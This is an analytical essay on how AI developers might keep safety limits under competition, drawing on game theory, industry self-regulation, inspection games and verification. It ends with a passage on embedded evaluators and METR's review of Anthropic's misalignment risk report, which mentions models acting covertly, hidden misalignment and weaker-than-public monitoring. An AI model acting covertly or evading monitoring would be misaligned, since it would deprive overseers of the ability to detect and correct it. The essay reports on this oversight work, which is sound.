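The model optimistically assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it destroyed everyone's gains equally, it would not change which developers were ahead, so selection would not discourage risk-taking. A far-sighted company could still slow down because of the shared hazard in the race models discussed earlier, but merely copying the most successful companies involves no such foresight.

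### Opting into a safety commitment

In this model, a regulator that punishes all unsafe development does harm when the risk is below the first threshold, because developers are then better off going fast. The regulator may not know the risk until the technology is in use. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) therefore let developers choose whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both sides of a race accept it, and only those who break it face a penalty.

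The most important type in this version accepts the commitment, keeps it if the other side has also accepted, and punishes a partner that breaks it. It plays unsafe against a developer that refuses to commit, so refusing openly gives no head start. By the payoffs above, and ignoring the small deduction for committing, two committed developers get 1/2 each, while any pair that includes a refuser gets (1 − p_r)s/2 each. Committed developers do better than those pairs when the risk p_r is above 1 − 1/s. The commitment lowers the risk at which selection starts to favour safety from 78 to 33 per cent, which is also where mutual safety becomes better for the developers as a group.

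Cheats, who accept the commitment and then break it, are harder to deal with. Punishment slows the cheat's development but may slow the punisher's too. If it takes 1 off the cheat's speed of 1.5 and only 0.3 off the punisher's speed of 1, the punisher is faster, at 0.7 against 0.5. If it slows the punisher by a full 1, the punisher stops and the cheat wins. Han and colleagues found that some cheats survived when punishment was this inefficient. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing instead of peers.

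This is mostly evidence for mutual commitments. The one type that plays safe without any agreement became dominant in the simulations only when the risk was high. The model also lets companies slow a rival's research directly, which they can rarely do in reality, though contracts and other legal devices might impose a comparable penalty. When it treats unsafe development as the better outcome, it counts only the developers' own payoffs. If a disaster also harmed the public, a risk just under 33 per cent would be very hard to defend.

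### Does competition destroy ethical behaviour?

Andrei Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) considers the same question in ordinary markets. It discusses child labour, corruption, high executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities, and blames much of this conduct on competition more than on greed. A factory that employs children has lower costs and can cut its prices. This reduces its competitors' income, so owners who once paid more to avoid child labour may no longer be able to afford it. Shleifer was more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct.

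In *The Morality of Markets* (2024), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole found that intense competition does not generally make profitable suppliers less ethical if they care about the consequences of their actions. Competition makes it easier for suppliers to win customers by lowering their ethical standards, but it also makes each customer less profitable, and the two effects can cancel out.

In an invented example, a firm has 1,000 customers and earns $10 on each. Cutting its price by $1 would bring in 100 more customers, worth about $1,000, but lose $1,000 on the existing ones, so the firm leaves its price alone. Then competition gets tougher, and the same cut would attract 500 customers. Prices fall until the firm earns $2 per customer, when those 500 are also worth about $1,000. If dropping a safeguard is worth $1 to each buyer, it attracts as many customers as the price cut would,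 so it earns the firm about $1,000 in either market. Tougher competition therefore doesn't increase the temptation to drop it.

But the cancellation happens only if prices can fall. If the product is already free to users, or a regulator has fixed its price, the firm may still gain $10 from each of the 500 new customers, which makes dropping the safeguard worth $5,000. Low margins also make safeguards harder to afford. A firm with a margin of $10 per customer can afford a safeguard that costs $5 per customer, but a firm with a margin of $2 can't. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that competition can force very ethical suppliers and non-profits to lower their standards, which is close to Shleifer's concern.

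### "If we don't, someone else will"

Competition also gives companies an excuse, since a company may say that refusing harmful business would achieve nothing because a rival would take it. This excuse is irrelevant to someone who thinks the sale is wrong in itself, but it has some merit for someone who judges actions by their consequences. If a sale earns $10 and does $40 of harm, and a rival would make the same sale with probability z, then refusing prevents only 40(1 − z) dollars of harm on average. Someone who judges by consequences and gives a dollar of harm the same weight as a dollar of earnings should therefore refuse if z is below three quarters.

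Rivals often replace only part of what a restrained firm gives up. In the earlier example of two firms choosing quantities, the rival replaced half, so z was one half and the excuse failed. The excuse can also be self-fulfilling, because firms may all accept business that each would refuse if it didn't expect the others to take it.

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir ran laboratory experiments to test the excuse that someone else could act selfishly in one's place. This possibility made people more willing to act selfishly, except when a social norm clearly condemned the action. A safety limit may therefore be most vulnerable to this excuse while people still disagree about whether breaking the limit is wrong.

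### Who pays for restraint

Let k be what restraint costs a firm per customer, including the profit from any sales it loses. Let m be its profit per customer before that cost, beyond the return its investors require. Let g be what it gains from the restraint through higher prices, lower wages, cheaper capital, and fewer accidents or lawsuits. The firm is viable if

m + g ≥ k.

Strong competition pushes m towards zero, and the people who deal with the firm then have to cover the whole cost of its restraint. A firm with a large m can pay that cost itself, at least until its owners object or a new competitor enters the market.

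*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), by Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao, describes an experiment on whether buyers will pay more for a product that harms no one. Firms in a laboratory market could make a cheap product that took 60 points from a third party, or spend 10 points more to make a harmless version. In Switzerland, the harmless version sold at a higher price and kept a little under half of the market. Its share generally held up when the researchers added competing sellers or gave buyers less information. In China, its share was about one sixth, although participants in the two countries showed similar concern for others outside the market. In both countries, people were less considerate as buyers than when they made a comparable choice alone.

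In the experiment, 10 points of extra cost prevented 60 points of certain harm to a particular person, and participants were spending money the researchers had given them. Safety work on an AI model may guard against an accident that probably would not have happened anyway, and most buyers cannot tell whether it prevented one. The experiment shows that a market with many sellers can support some restraint, but its percentages are a poor guide to what customers would pay for a safer AI model.

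Workers may also help constrained companies survive by accepting lower pay to work for them. Frank asked students at Cornell University how much more they would need to be paid to write advertisements for a cigarette brand instead of for the American Cancer Society. Their average answer was about $24,000 a year. The choices were hypothetical, and people may overstate their principles when nothing is at stake. But a company competing for a few hundred scarce researchers could gain a great deal if they had even a modest preference for employers whose principles they share.

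Some investors make a similar sacrifice by avoiding certain shares. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in *The Price of Sin* (2009) that shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies had earned higher returns than comparable shares, as one would expect if many institutions refused to hold them. Raising capital then costs those companies somewhat more, but this gives restrained firms only a limited advantage because less scrupulous investors can buy the shares that others avoid.

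Even if m + g exceeds k, a company with large fixed costs needs enough customers to cover them. Suppose that building an AI model costs $1 billion and that an ordinary company earns $100 a year from each user. The ordinary company needs 10 million users to recover the cost in a year. A careful company spends $20 more per user and charges $10 more, so it earns $90 per user and needs 11.1 million. If only 8 million people will pay the higher price, the careful company makes money on each user but can't recover its costs within the year.

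If a careful company attracts enough customers, its rivals may adopt the same constraints, which is what Anthropic hopes for when it speaks of a "race to the top". The company could then no longer charge more for being careful, but its rivals would have the same added costs. Rivals have less time to follow in a winner-take-all race, because the company that comes second may have no revenue to survive on. A careful coffee producer, by contrast, can survive for decades with a tenth of the market.

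## Making a limit hard to abandon

A careful company depends on customers, staff or investors rewarding its restraint, which they will do only if they expect it to last. Even a sincere company may have trouble convincing them, because they often have to decide whether to reward it before it has given anything up to keep the limit.

Suppose a company promises not to release its next AI model until outside testers have finished with it. Customers who believe the promise sign contracts worth $50 million in profit. There is a one-in-five chance that the tests run three months late, and the company would lose $200 million by waiting. Otherwise the promise costs nothing. The expected cost is therefore $40 million, so the company does better by making and keeping the promise than by making none. But if the tests run late, the company already has its contracts and can avoid the $200 million loss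 by releasing the model anyway.

Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that is best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though the company foresaw everything that happened in between. Customers who work this out won't believe the promise, so the company loses the $50 million even if it meant what it said.

### How large a penalty has to be

A promise is credible if breaking it costs more than it gains. Let G be the gain from breaking it, F the amount the company would then forfeit, and d the probability that someone proves the breach. The company does better to keep its word if

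dF > G.

Suppose the company deposits a bond with a bank, which will pay the money to a charity if an auditor finds that the model came out early. If the auditor is certain to notice, any bond above $200 million is enough. If the auditor has only an 80 per cent chance of proving it, the bond has to exceed $250 million. If the company deposits $260 million for a year and the money earns 2 percentage points less than it would in the business, the bond costs $5.2 million. Like Schelling's house buyer, the company still gains by binding itself, because it ends up $4.8 million better off than if it had promised nothing.

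The bond has to match the most the company could gain by breaking its promise, which may be hard to predict in a fast-growing market. If an early release turns out to be worth $2 billion, a $260 million bond won't prevent it. Pledging shares instead of cash helps a little, because their value rises with the company's. But a company worth $10 billion that could gain $2 billion by breaking its promise would have to pledge more than a sixth of its shares.

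It also matters who gets the money. If the bank destroyed it, everyone involved might agree to call off the penalty when it came due. A charity that stands to receive $260 million has no reason to agree. A rival would also insist on payment, but it would have a reason to provoke a breach.

### Who can undo each device

A public promise is the easiest commitment to make and to withdraw. A company can rewrite it at any time, and the only penalty is what customers, employees and the press choose to impose. That penalty may be very small if the company needs their goodwill less than it once did, or if its rivals are dropping similar promises.

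A contract gives another party the right to enforce the limit, but that party can also waive it, and a customer who wants the new model early probably will. English and American courts also tend to refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the interest it protects, so a company can't set the penalty in an ordinary contract as high as it likes.

Companies can write a limit into their charter, but directors and shareholders can usually amend the charter together. The limit is harder to remove if amendments also require the consent of trustees who have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it gave such trustees the power to choose some of its directors, and eventually most of them. But it also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement.

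An independent board can block a release, though whoever appoints the directors can replace them. Staff and investors may also be able to overrule a board in practice. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The board had full legal authority but could not uphold its decision, although it was not enforcing a particular safety limit.

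Liability is harder to escape, since a company can't cancel its duty to compensate strangers it harms. The penalty also grows with the damage, but only up to what the company has. A company with $10 billion loses no more from a $100 billion accident than from a $10 billion one, unless the law makes it carry insurance. A company that breaks its own limit without causing harm also pays nothing.

If the limit is a law, only legislators, regulators or courts can lift it. A law normally binds domestic rivals as well, so the constraint is no longer one-sided at home, though it may still be abroad. The company can still lobby for repeal, and its rivals now have a reason to help.

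### Commitments that wait for a match

All these devices can hold a company to its limit while a rival takes advantage. A company can avoid that by making a commitment that takes effect only if the rival makes a matching one. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorce in which each spouse may hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates if the other spouse's lawyer is also flexible and is aggressive otherwise.

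The same idea works in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let each player either sign a conditional pledge or remain uncommitted. The pledge makes its signer hold back if the other player has signed too, and race otherwise. A's payoff comes first:

| | B signs | B doesn't sign, and races | B doesn't sign, but holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
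| **A doesn't sign, and races** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **A doesn't sign, but holds back** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

A does at least as well by signing as by not signing, whatever B does. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and only 1 or 0 otherwise. If B races without signing, a signed A races too and gets 1, instead of the 0 it would get by holding back. Both players signing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and neither risks anything by going first. A player who holds back without signing does badly, because uncommitted players' choices are private in the model and signers treat them all as racers.

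Kalai and colleagues prove a much more general result. For any finite two-player game, there is a set of voluntary commitment devices that can support any feasible pair of average payoffs as an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself. In this prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. The players meet only once, so conditional commitments can replace the threat of future retaliation and work even for impatient players.

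Some of these outcomes require a lottery. In another of their games, a player who goes ahead alone gets 10 and the other gets 0, while both get 2 if both go ahead. The players do better if they draw lots for who goes ahead, which gives each an average of 5. To keep the draw fair, each secretly picks heads or tails. One player wins if the picks match, and the other wins if they differ. Neither can improve its odds as long as the other picks at random.

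Conditional promises have to be worded carefully. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two players each promise to copy the other's action, they keep their promises whether both show restraint or both race, so the promises don't determine which happens. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each side's commitment depend on the other side's commitment, such as the text of its pledge, rather than on the resulting action.

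Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 concept of program equilibrium makes a limit hard to abandon by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other's code. For example, a program might hold back if the other program is identical to itself and race if it isn't. When both players submit this program, neither can gain by submitting a different one. However, one stray character in either program would set off a race.

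Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may have no natural counterpart in real life. Two companies that agreed to slow down together would need somebody to enforce the pledge, and might break antitrust law. They may also be reluctant to reveal how advanced their systems are. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to players with private information. It gives examples in which players can reach an efficient outcome only if they can make disclosure conditional.

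A conditional pledge protects its signer from exploitation, but if the rival refuses to sign, both players race as they would have without it.

### Responsible Care

Companies also bind themselves through trade associations, whose codes apply only to members. Researchers can therefore compare firms that accepted a limit with competitors that didn't.

The best-studied code is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The association required its members, about 180 firms in the late 1990s, to accept ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Firms had to keep reducing waste, but the code didn't specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress, and the association expelled no firm for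 falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical firms. They used reports that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, filed with the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

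Members improved more slowly than non-members, by an average of 0.045 points a year on the researchers' scale of relative emissions, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, but that test depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Among non-members, the yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before the code existed, compared with only about 2 points higher among members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the whole period, but the code doesn't seem to have been the reason its members improved.

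Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, as one would expect, since they suffer most when the industry has a bad name. But firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave these firms cover, because outsiders could not easily tell which members followed the code.

A more charitable explanation is that firms joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted help. In that case, a simple comparison of members with non-members would make the programme look worse than it was. In a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found signs that such firms tended to join. To correct for this, they used information about each firm's other plants. For instance, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner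 to join, but should not directly change emissions at the firm's Louisiana plant.

The correction did not make the programme look effective. In the published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. The study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase is equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The method assumes that a firm which cleans up one plant doesn't learn how to clean up its others more cheaply.

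The same two researchers found a large benefit when they looked at accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 per cent reduction. With another statistical method, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Perhaps members took the safety codes more seriously because an accident can wreck a firm's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, competition and weak enforcement are less of a threat to limits that also protect the company that accepts them.

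### Inspections, customers and expulsion

In 2005, the association began requiring certification by outside auditors. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,136 plants. They found no statistically significant effect on accidents. The audits may have helped in other ways, but this is some evidence that outside audits aren't enough to fix a weak code.

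Chemical distributors had a stricter code. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside verifier, and later expelled nine more for refusing on-site inspections. The association could be strict because the distributors' suppliers wanted it to be. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check how distributors handled their products, and a distributor that failed the check could lose business. The manufacturers' association had less power over its members, some of which reportedly resigned when it pressed them to improve. Nash found no study of whether the distributors' code made them safer, so the expulsions show only that a trade association can punish its members when membership is worth enough to them.

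### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They had good reason to worry about each other's plants, because another accident could turn the public against all of them. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also makes them share the cost of a serious accident once the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance.

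INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities, and gives the plant a grade. It keeps its reports from the public, but chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare with the others. An executive with a poor grade has to face other executives whose companies would suffer from an accident at that plant. Grades also affect insurance premiums, according to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, and pressure from INPO can lead an operator to shut down a plant. When some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, the industry gave it more authority.

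INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a plant to close. The sociologist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main history of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Rees judged INPO highly successful, and no US reactor has since had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. INPO had sanctions and Responsible Care didn't, and King and Lenox offer this as a hypothesis for why only INPO worked, but the two programmes differ in too many ways to establish it. Far fewer companies run nuclear plants, and in INPO's early decades regulation protected most of them from price competition, so a careful utility had little reason to fear losing customers to a careless one. Nearly every operator also joined at about the same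 time, so there is no group of non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which could explain part of the improvement.

INPO's history therefore offers little evidence on whether one company can keep a limit that its rivals reject. It does show that competitors can submit to intrusive inspection for decades when a disaster at one would hurt them all and a regulator can punish those who resist. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling, but its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that it would supplement strong federal regulation.

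INPO's members now face competitors that have not joined. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several others said they might join later, and most have not yet built a reactor. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a plant and at what price, so they may eventually push these companies to join. The NRC plans fewer inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended this by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. If that culture depends partly on fear of the regulator, fewer inspections could weaken it.

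### The case against rigid limits

A company has to write its limit before it knows what the danger will look like, and the harder the limit is to change, the longer any mistakes in it will last. For example, a rule that forbids any release before a three-month test could delay an urgent security fix. A rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power may miss a smaller model that turns out to be more dangerous.

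Large penalties also make an auditor's mistakes expensive. In the earlier example, the company gained $4.8 million by posting a bond of $260 million. If the auditor had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly finding a breach, such errors would cost the company $5.2 million on average. That is more than it gained, so it would do better not to make the promise, or it might make a vaguer one that nobody could prove it had broken.

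A harsh penalty may distort the company's judgement too. Suppose a company must halt development if its tests show that a model is dangerous. If the results are ambiguous and a halt would cost billions, the people interpreting the results will be under great pressure to decide that the model is not dangerous. They could do this without lying, by asking for another test or questioning the method. Holden Karnofsky raised concerns of this kind in defending Anthropic's decision to revise its safety policy.

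A milder rule can prevent more harm than a strict one if testers report more honestly under it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest testers would identify 90 per cent of dangerous models, but that testers admit to only 30 per cent when the rule requires a complete halt. The strict rule then removes 30 per cent of the risk. A milder rule that requires only safeguards that halve the risk would remove 45 per cent, provided testers remain honest. The strict rule would remove more if testers under pressure still admitted to more than 45 per cent of dangerous models.

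The main objection to flexibility is that companies will use it when the limit matters most. In the earlier example, the promise to wait for the testers did not disadvantage the company in four cases out of five. If the company can withdraw the promise whenever competition becomes too intense, it will keep it in those four cases and withdraw it in the fifth. It then behaves exactly as it would have without a promise, except that customers may have paid for one. A long record of compliance proves little, because the company may never have had a reason to break its promise.

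Some of this conflict arises because the same people judge the danger, stand to lose from stopping and can rewrite the rule. Outside testers who lose nothing from a halt have less reason to explain away a bad result, as long as the company doesn't choose and pay them. A notice period can make the limit harder to escape while still letting the company correct mistakes. If changes to the limit take effect only after six months, the company in the example cannot rewrite its promise to avoid a three-month delay, but it can still fix a bad rule before the next model. Urgent security fixes would need a narrow exception, preferably with approval from outside the company.

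The hardest exception to write is one that lifts the limit when a rival races ahead. A company without this exception may keep its limit until the company no longer matters in the market, but a company with it can drop the limit whenever the rival races, or whenever the company says the rival is racing. The exception is much harder to abuse if it depends on something outsiders can confirm, such as the public release of a more capable model without comparable tests. But a rival may make its most important progress in private, where neither the company nor anyone judging its claim can easily see it.

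## Checking whether the other side is restrained

A player that accepts a limit has to convince others that it is keeping the limit and find out whether its rival is racing. In the stag hunt described earlier, the rival holds back only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the limit is real, so good evidence can change its choice. Conditional restraint requires the constrained player to monitor its rival, because it can't respond to a speed-up it doesn't know about, and slower detection weakens its threat to respond.

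A company can usually prove its own restraint more easily than it can check a rival's, because it can invite inspectors into its own offices but not into the rival's. If the rival has accepted no limit, there is no promise to verify, and the constrained company wants to know how fast the rival is progressing. The rival may prefer to hide this, or to exaggerate it to impress investors. Even a willing company may struggle to prove its restraint, since inspectors can confirm that one data centre is idle without knowing whether the company is using another.

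### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a player that breaks a limit gains g if nobody notices and loses f if somebody does, both compared with keeping the limit. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pf on average. It doesn't pay if pf is at least (1 − p)g, which means

p ≥ g/(g + f).

If a side gains 2 by breaking the constraint undetected (g) and loses 6 if detected (f), a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to cancel the expected gain, because 0.75 × 2 equals 0.25 × 6.

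This condition is equivalent to dF > G from the bond example, because f equals the penalty F minus the gain G, which the company kept even when caught.

Weak checks can add up. If each monthly inspection has a 10 per cent chance of finding a breach and the evidence lasts three months, three independent inspections have a 27 per cent chance of finding it. But a large prize can make even good inspections inadequate. If g rises to 54, the chance of detection has to be 90 per cent. The same problem arises if the winner of a race would be too powerful for anyone to punish, because f is then close to zero.

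### Why some cheating remains

The condition treats the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors decide how often to look. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1 and always finds a breach in time to prevent any harm, while a missed breach costs the inspector 10. The inspector's payoff comes first:

| | Player complies | Player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector checks** | −1, 0 | −1, −6 |
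| **Inspector doesn't check** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

If the player always complies, the inspector saves money by staying away. The player then starts to cheat, the inspector comes back, and the player complies again, so in the only equilibrium both randomise. The inspector checks 25 per cent of the time, which leaves the player indifferent between complying and cheating. The player cheats 10 per cent of the time, which makes the expected cost of staying away equal to the cost of an inspection. A breach goes unnoticed in 7.5 per cent of periods.

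Harsher punishment doesn't reduce cheating in this game. If f triples to 18, the inspector needs to check only 10 per cent of the time, but the player still cheats 10 per cent of the time, because the cheating rate depends on the inspector's payoffs. Halving the cost of inspections, however, halves the cheating rate.

The inspector can do even better by committing in advance, as the mathematician Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s. If it publicly commits to checking 26 per cent of the time, the player's best choice is always to comply. The inspector then loses 0.26 on average, compared with 1 in the equilibrium without commitment. Permanent inspectors with their own budget make such a commitment more believable, since nobody has to decide whether each visit is worth the money.

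### False alarms

Real inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose two rivals check each other every month, and 5 per cent of checks on a compliant rival raise a false alarm. If the first alarm ends the arrangement, it has only a 29 per cent chance of lasting a year, even when both sides comply fully.

Most alarms may be false when cheating is rare. If a player breaks the limit in 20 months out of 1,000, the checks produce 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. A rival that treats every alarm as proof would be wrong almost three times in four.

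A second, independent check after each alarm solves much of this problem. If it is as accurate as the first, the false alarm rate falls to 0.25 per cent a month and the arrangement's chance of lasting a year rises to 94 per cent. The chance of catching a breach falls from 90 to 81 per cent, still far above the 25 per cent needed when g is 2. But if g is 54, requiring confirmation makes cheating worthwhile, so the two sides can wait for confirmation only when the temptation to cheat is moderate.

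### What inspections may give away

In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal information an attacker needs. For example, an inspector who counts a state's missiles may learn where they are.

Suppose a state has 20 missile sites and promises not to install a banned warhead at any of them. Inspectors who visit five sites at random have a 25 per cent chance of finding a single breach. That is just enough to deter cheating when the gain from undetected cheating (g) is 2 and the loss from being caught (f) is 6. If an enemy would need to know the layout of more than eight sites to plan a successful surprise attack, inspectors can visit between five and eight sites and deter cheating without endangering the state. But if g rises to 6, inspectors need a 50 per cent chance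 of detection and have to visit at least ten sites. Those visits would reveal enough for a surprise attack, so the state refuses inspection even if it intends to comply.

Inspection is riskier when only one side allows it, because that side reveals information to its rival and learns nothing in return. Mutual inspection gives both sides information and makes each less afraid of what it can't see. An AI company has to protect its methods as well as its locations. Someone who can confirm that the company limits its training runs may also learn how to make those runs more efficient. If a rival gets hold of that knowledge, the company's attempt to prove its restraint will have helped the rival move faster.

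An independent inspector can reduce this risk by seeing the evidence and publishing only its conclusions. Outsiders then have to trust the inspector, which also becomes a target for thieves. The nonprofit METR (2026), which tests advanced AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

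### What outsiders can see of AI development

Outsiders know much more about the equipment for building AI than about what companies do with it.

| | What outsiders can often estimate | What usually requires access |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Production, sales and exports | Who is using a particular chip, and for what |
| **Data centres** | Location, size and power supply | The share of capacity used for training |
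| **Training runs** | Rough size, after a company announces a model | Timing, methods and unannounced runs |
| **Internal models** | What companies disclose or staff leak | Capabilities before release |

A large data centre is hard to hide, because satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment and it needs a large supply of electricity. But the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and the building looks much the same from above in each case. Internal models are even harder to observe. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covered an internal model, "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models. Rivals who judged the company by its products would have underestimated its capabilities.

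Outside evaluators already examine some of what happens inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the dangers of AI agents that the companies use internally. Evaluators also test models before release, though a test can be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. When METR assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the published summary.

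Other methods are still proposals, and no rival developers have publicly adopted any of them to enforce a limit on each other. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to see whether the records matched the snapshots. If inspectors also knew where the chips were, they could check whether developers were keeping to a limit on the size of training runs without watching each run. Engineers and legislators have worked on ways for a chip to confirm its approximate location. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk called for American and Chinese companies to test each other's models before release.

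### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in trying to prove its restraint. In September, its chief executive committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.

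Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for its rivals, although Amodei asked governments to require the same of them. The commitment limits the company's secrecy but doesn't limit its speed. Amodei still considers it the key step for verifying any later promise about speed, because the evaluators could tell outsiders whether the company was keeping that promise.

The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced on September 18 that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

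METR's access began in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received equipment and office space from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

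Two days before METR's access was announced, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about exposing trade secrets.

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. It nevertheless pays Accenture, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 without pay, but some critics object to its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that sceptics think these ties would make METR unacceptable to competitors. This is a serious drawback if the purpose is to reassure competitors, because even an honest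 report has little effect on a rival that doesn't trust the people who wrote it.

Evaluators also need somebody to act on what they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves, and that other measures are needed, such as a duty to fix the problems they find. In the deterrence condition, embedded evaluators can raise p, the chance that someone notices a breach. The loss f still depends on how customers, staff, investors and regulators respond, so even certain detection won't deter a company if none of them cares.

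### METR's October review

A review that METR published on October 20 shows how much outsiders can learn from a company's documents. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, was low as of July 2026. Its argument included the claims that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from less pervasive kinds.

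Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so the older terms applied, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

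The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a light review therefore revealed something that readers of the public report could not have discovered.

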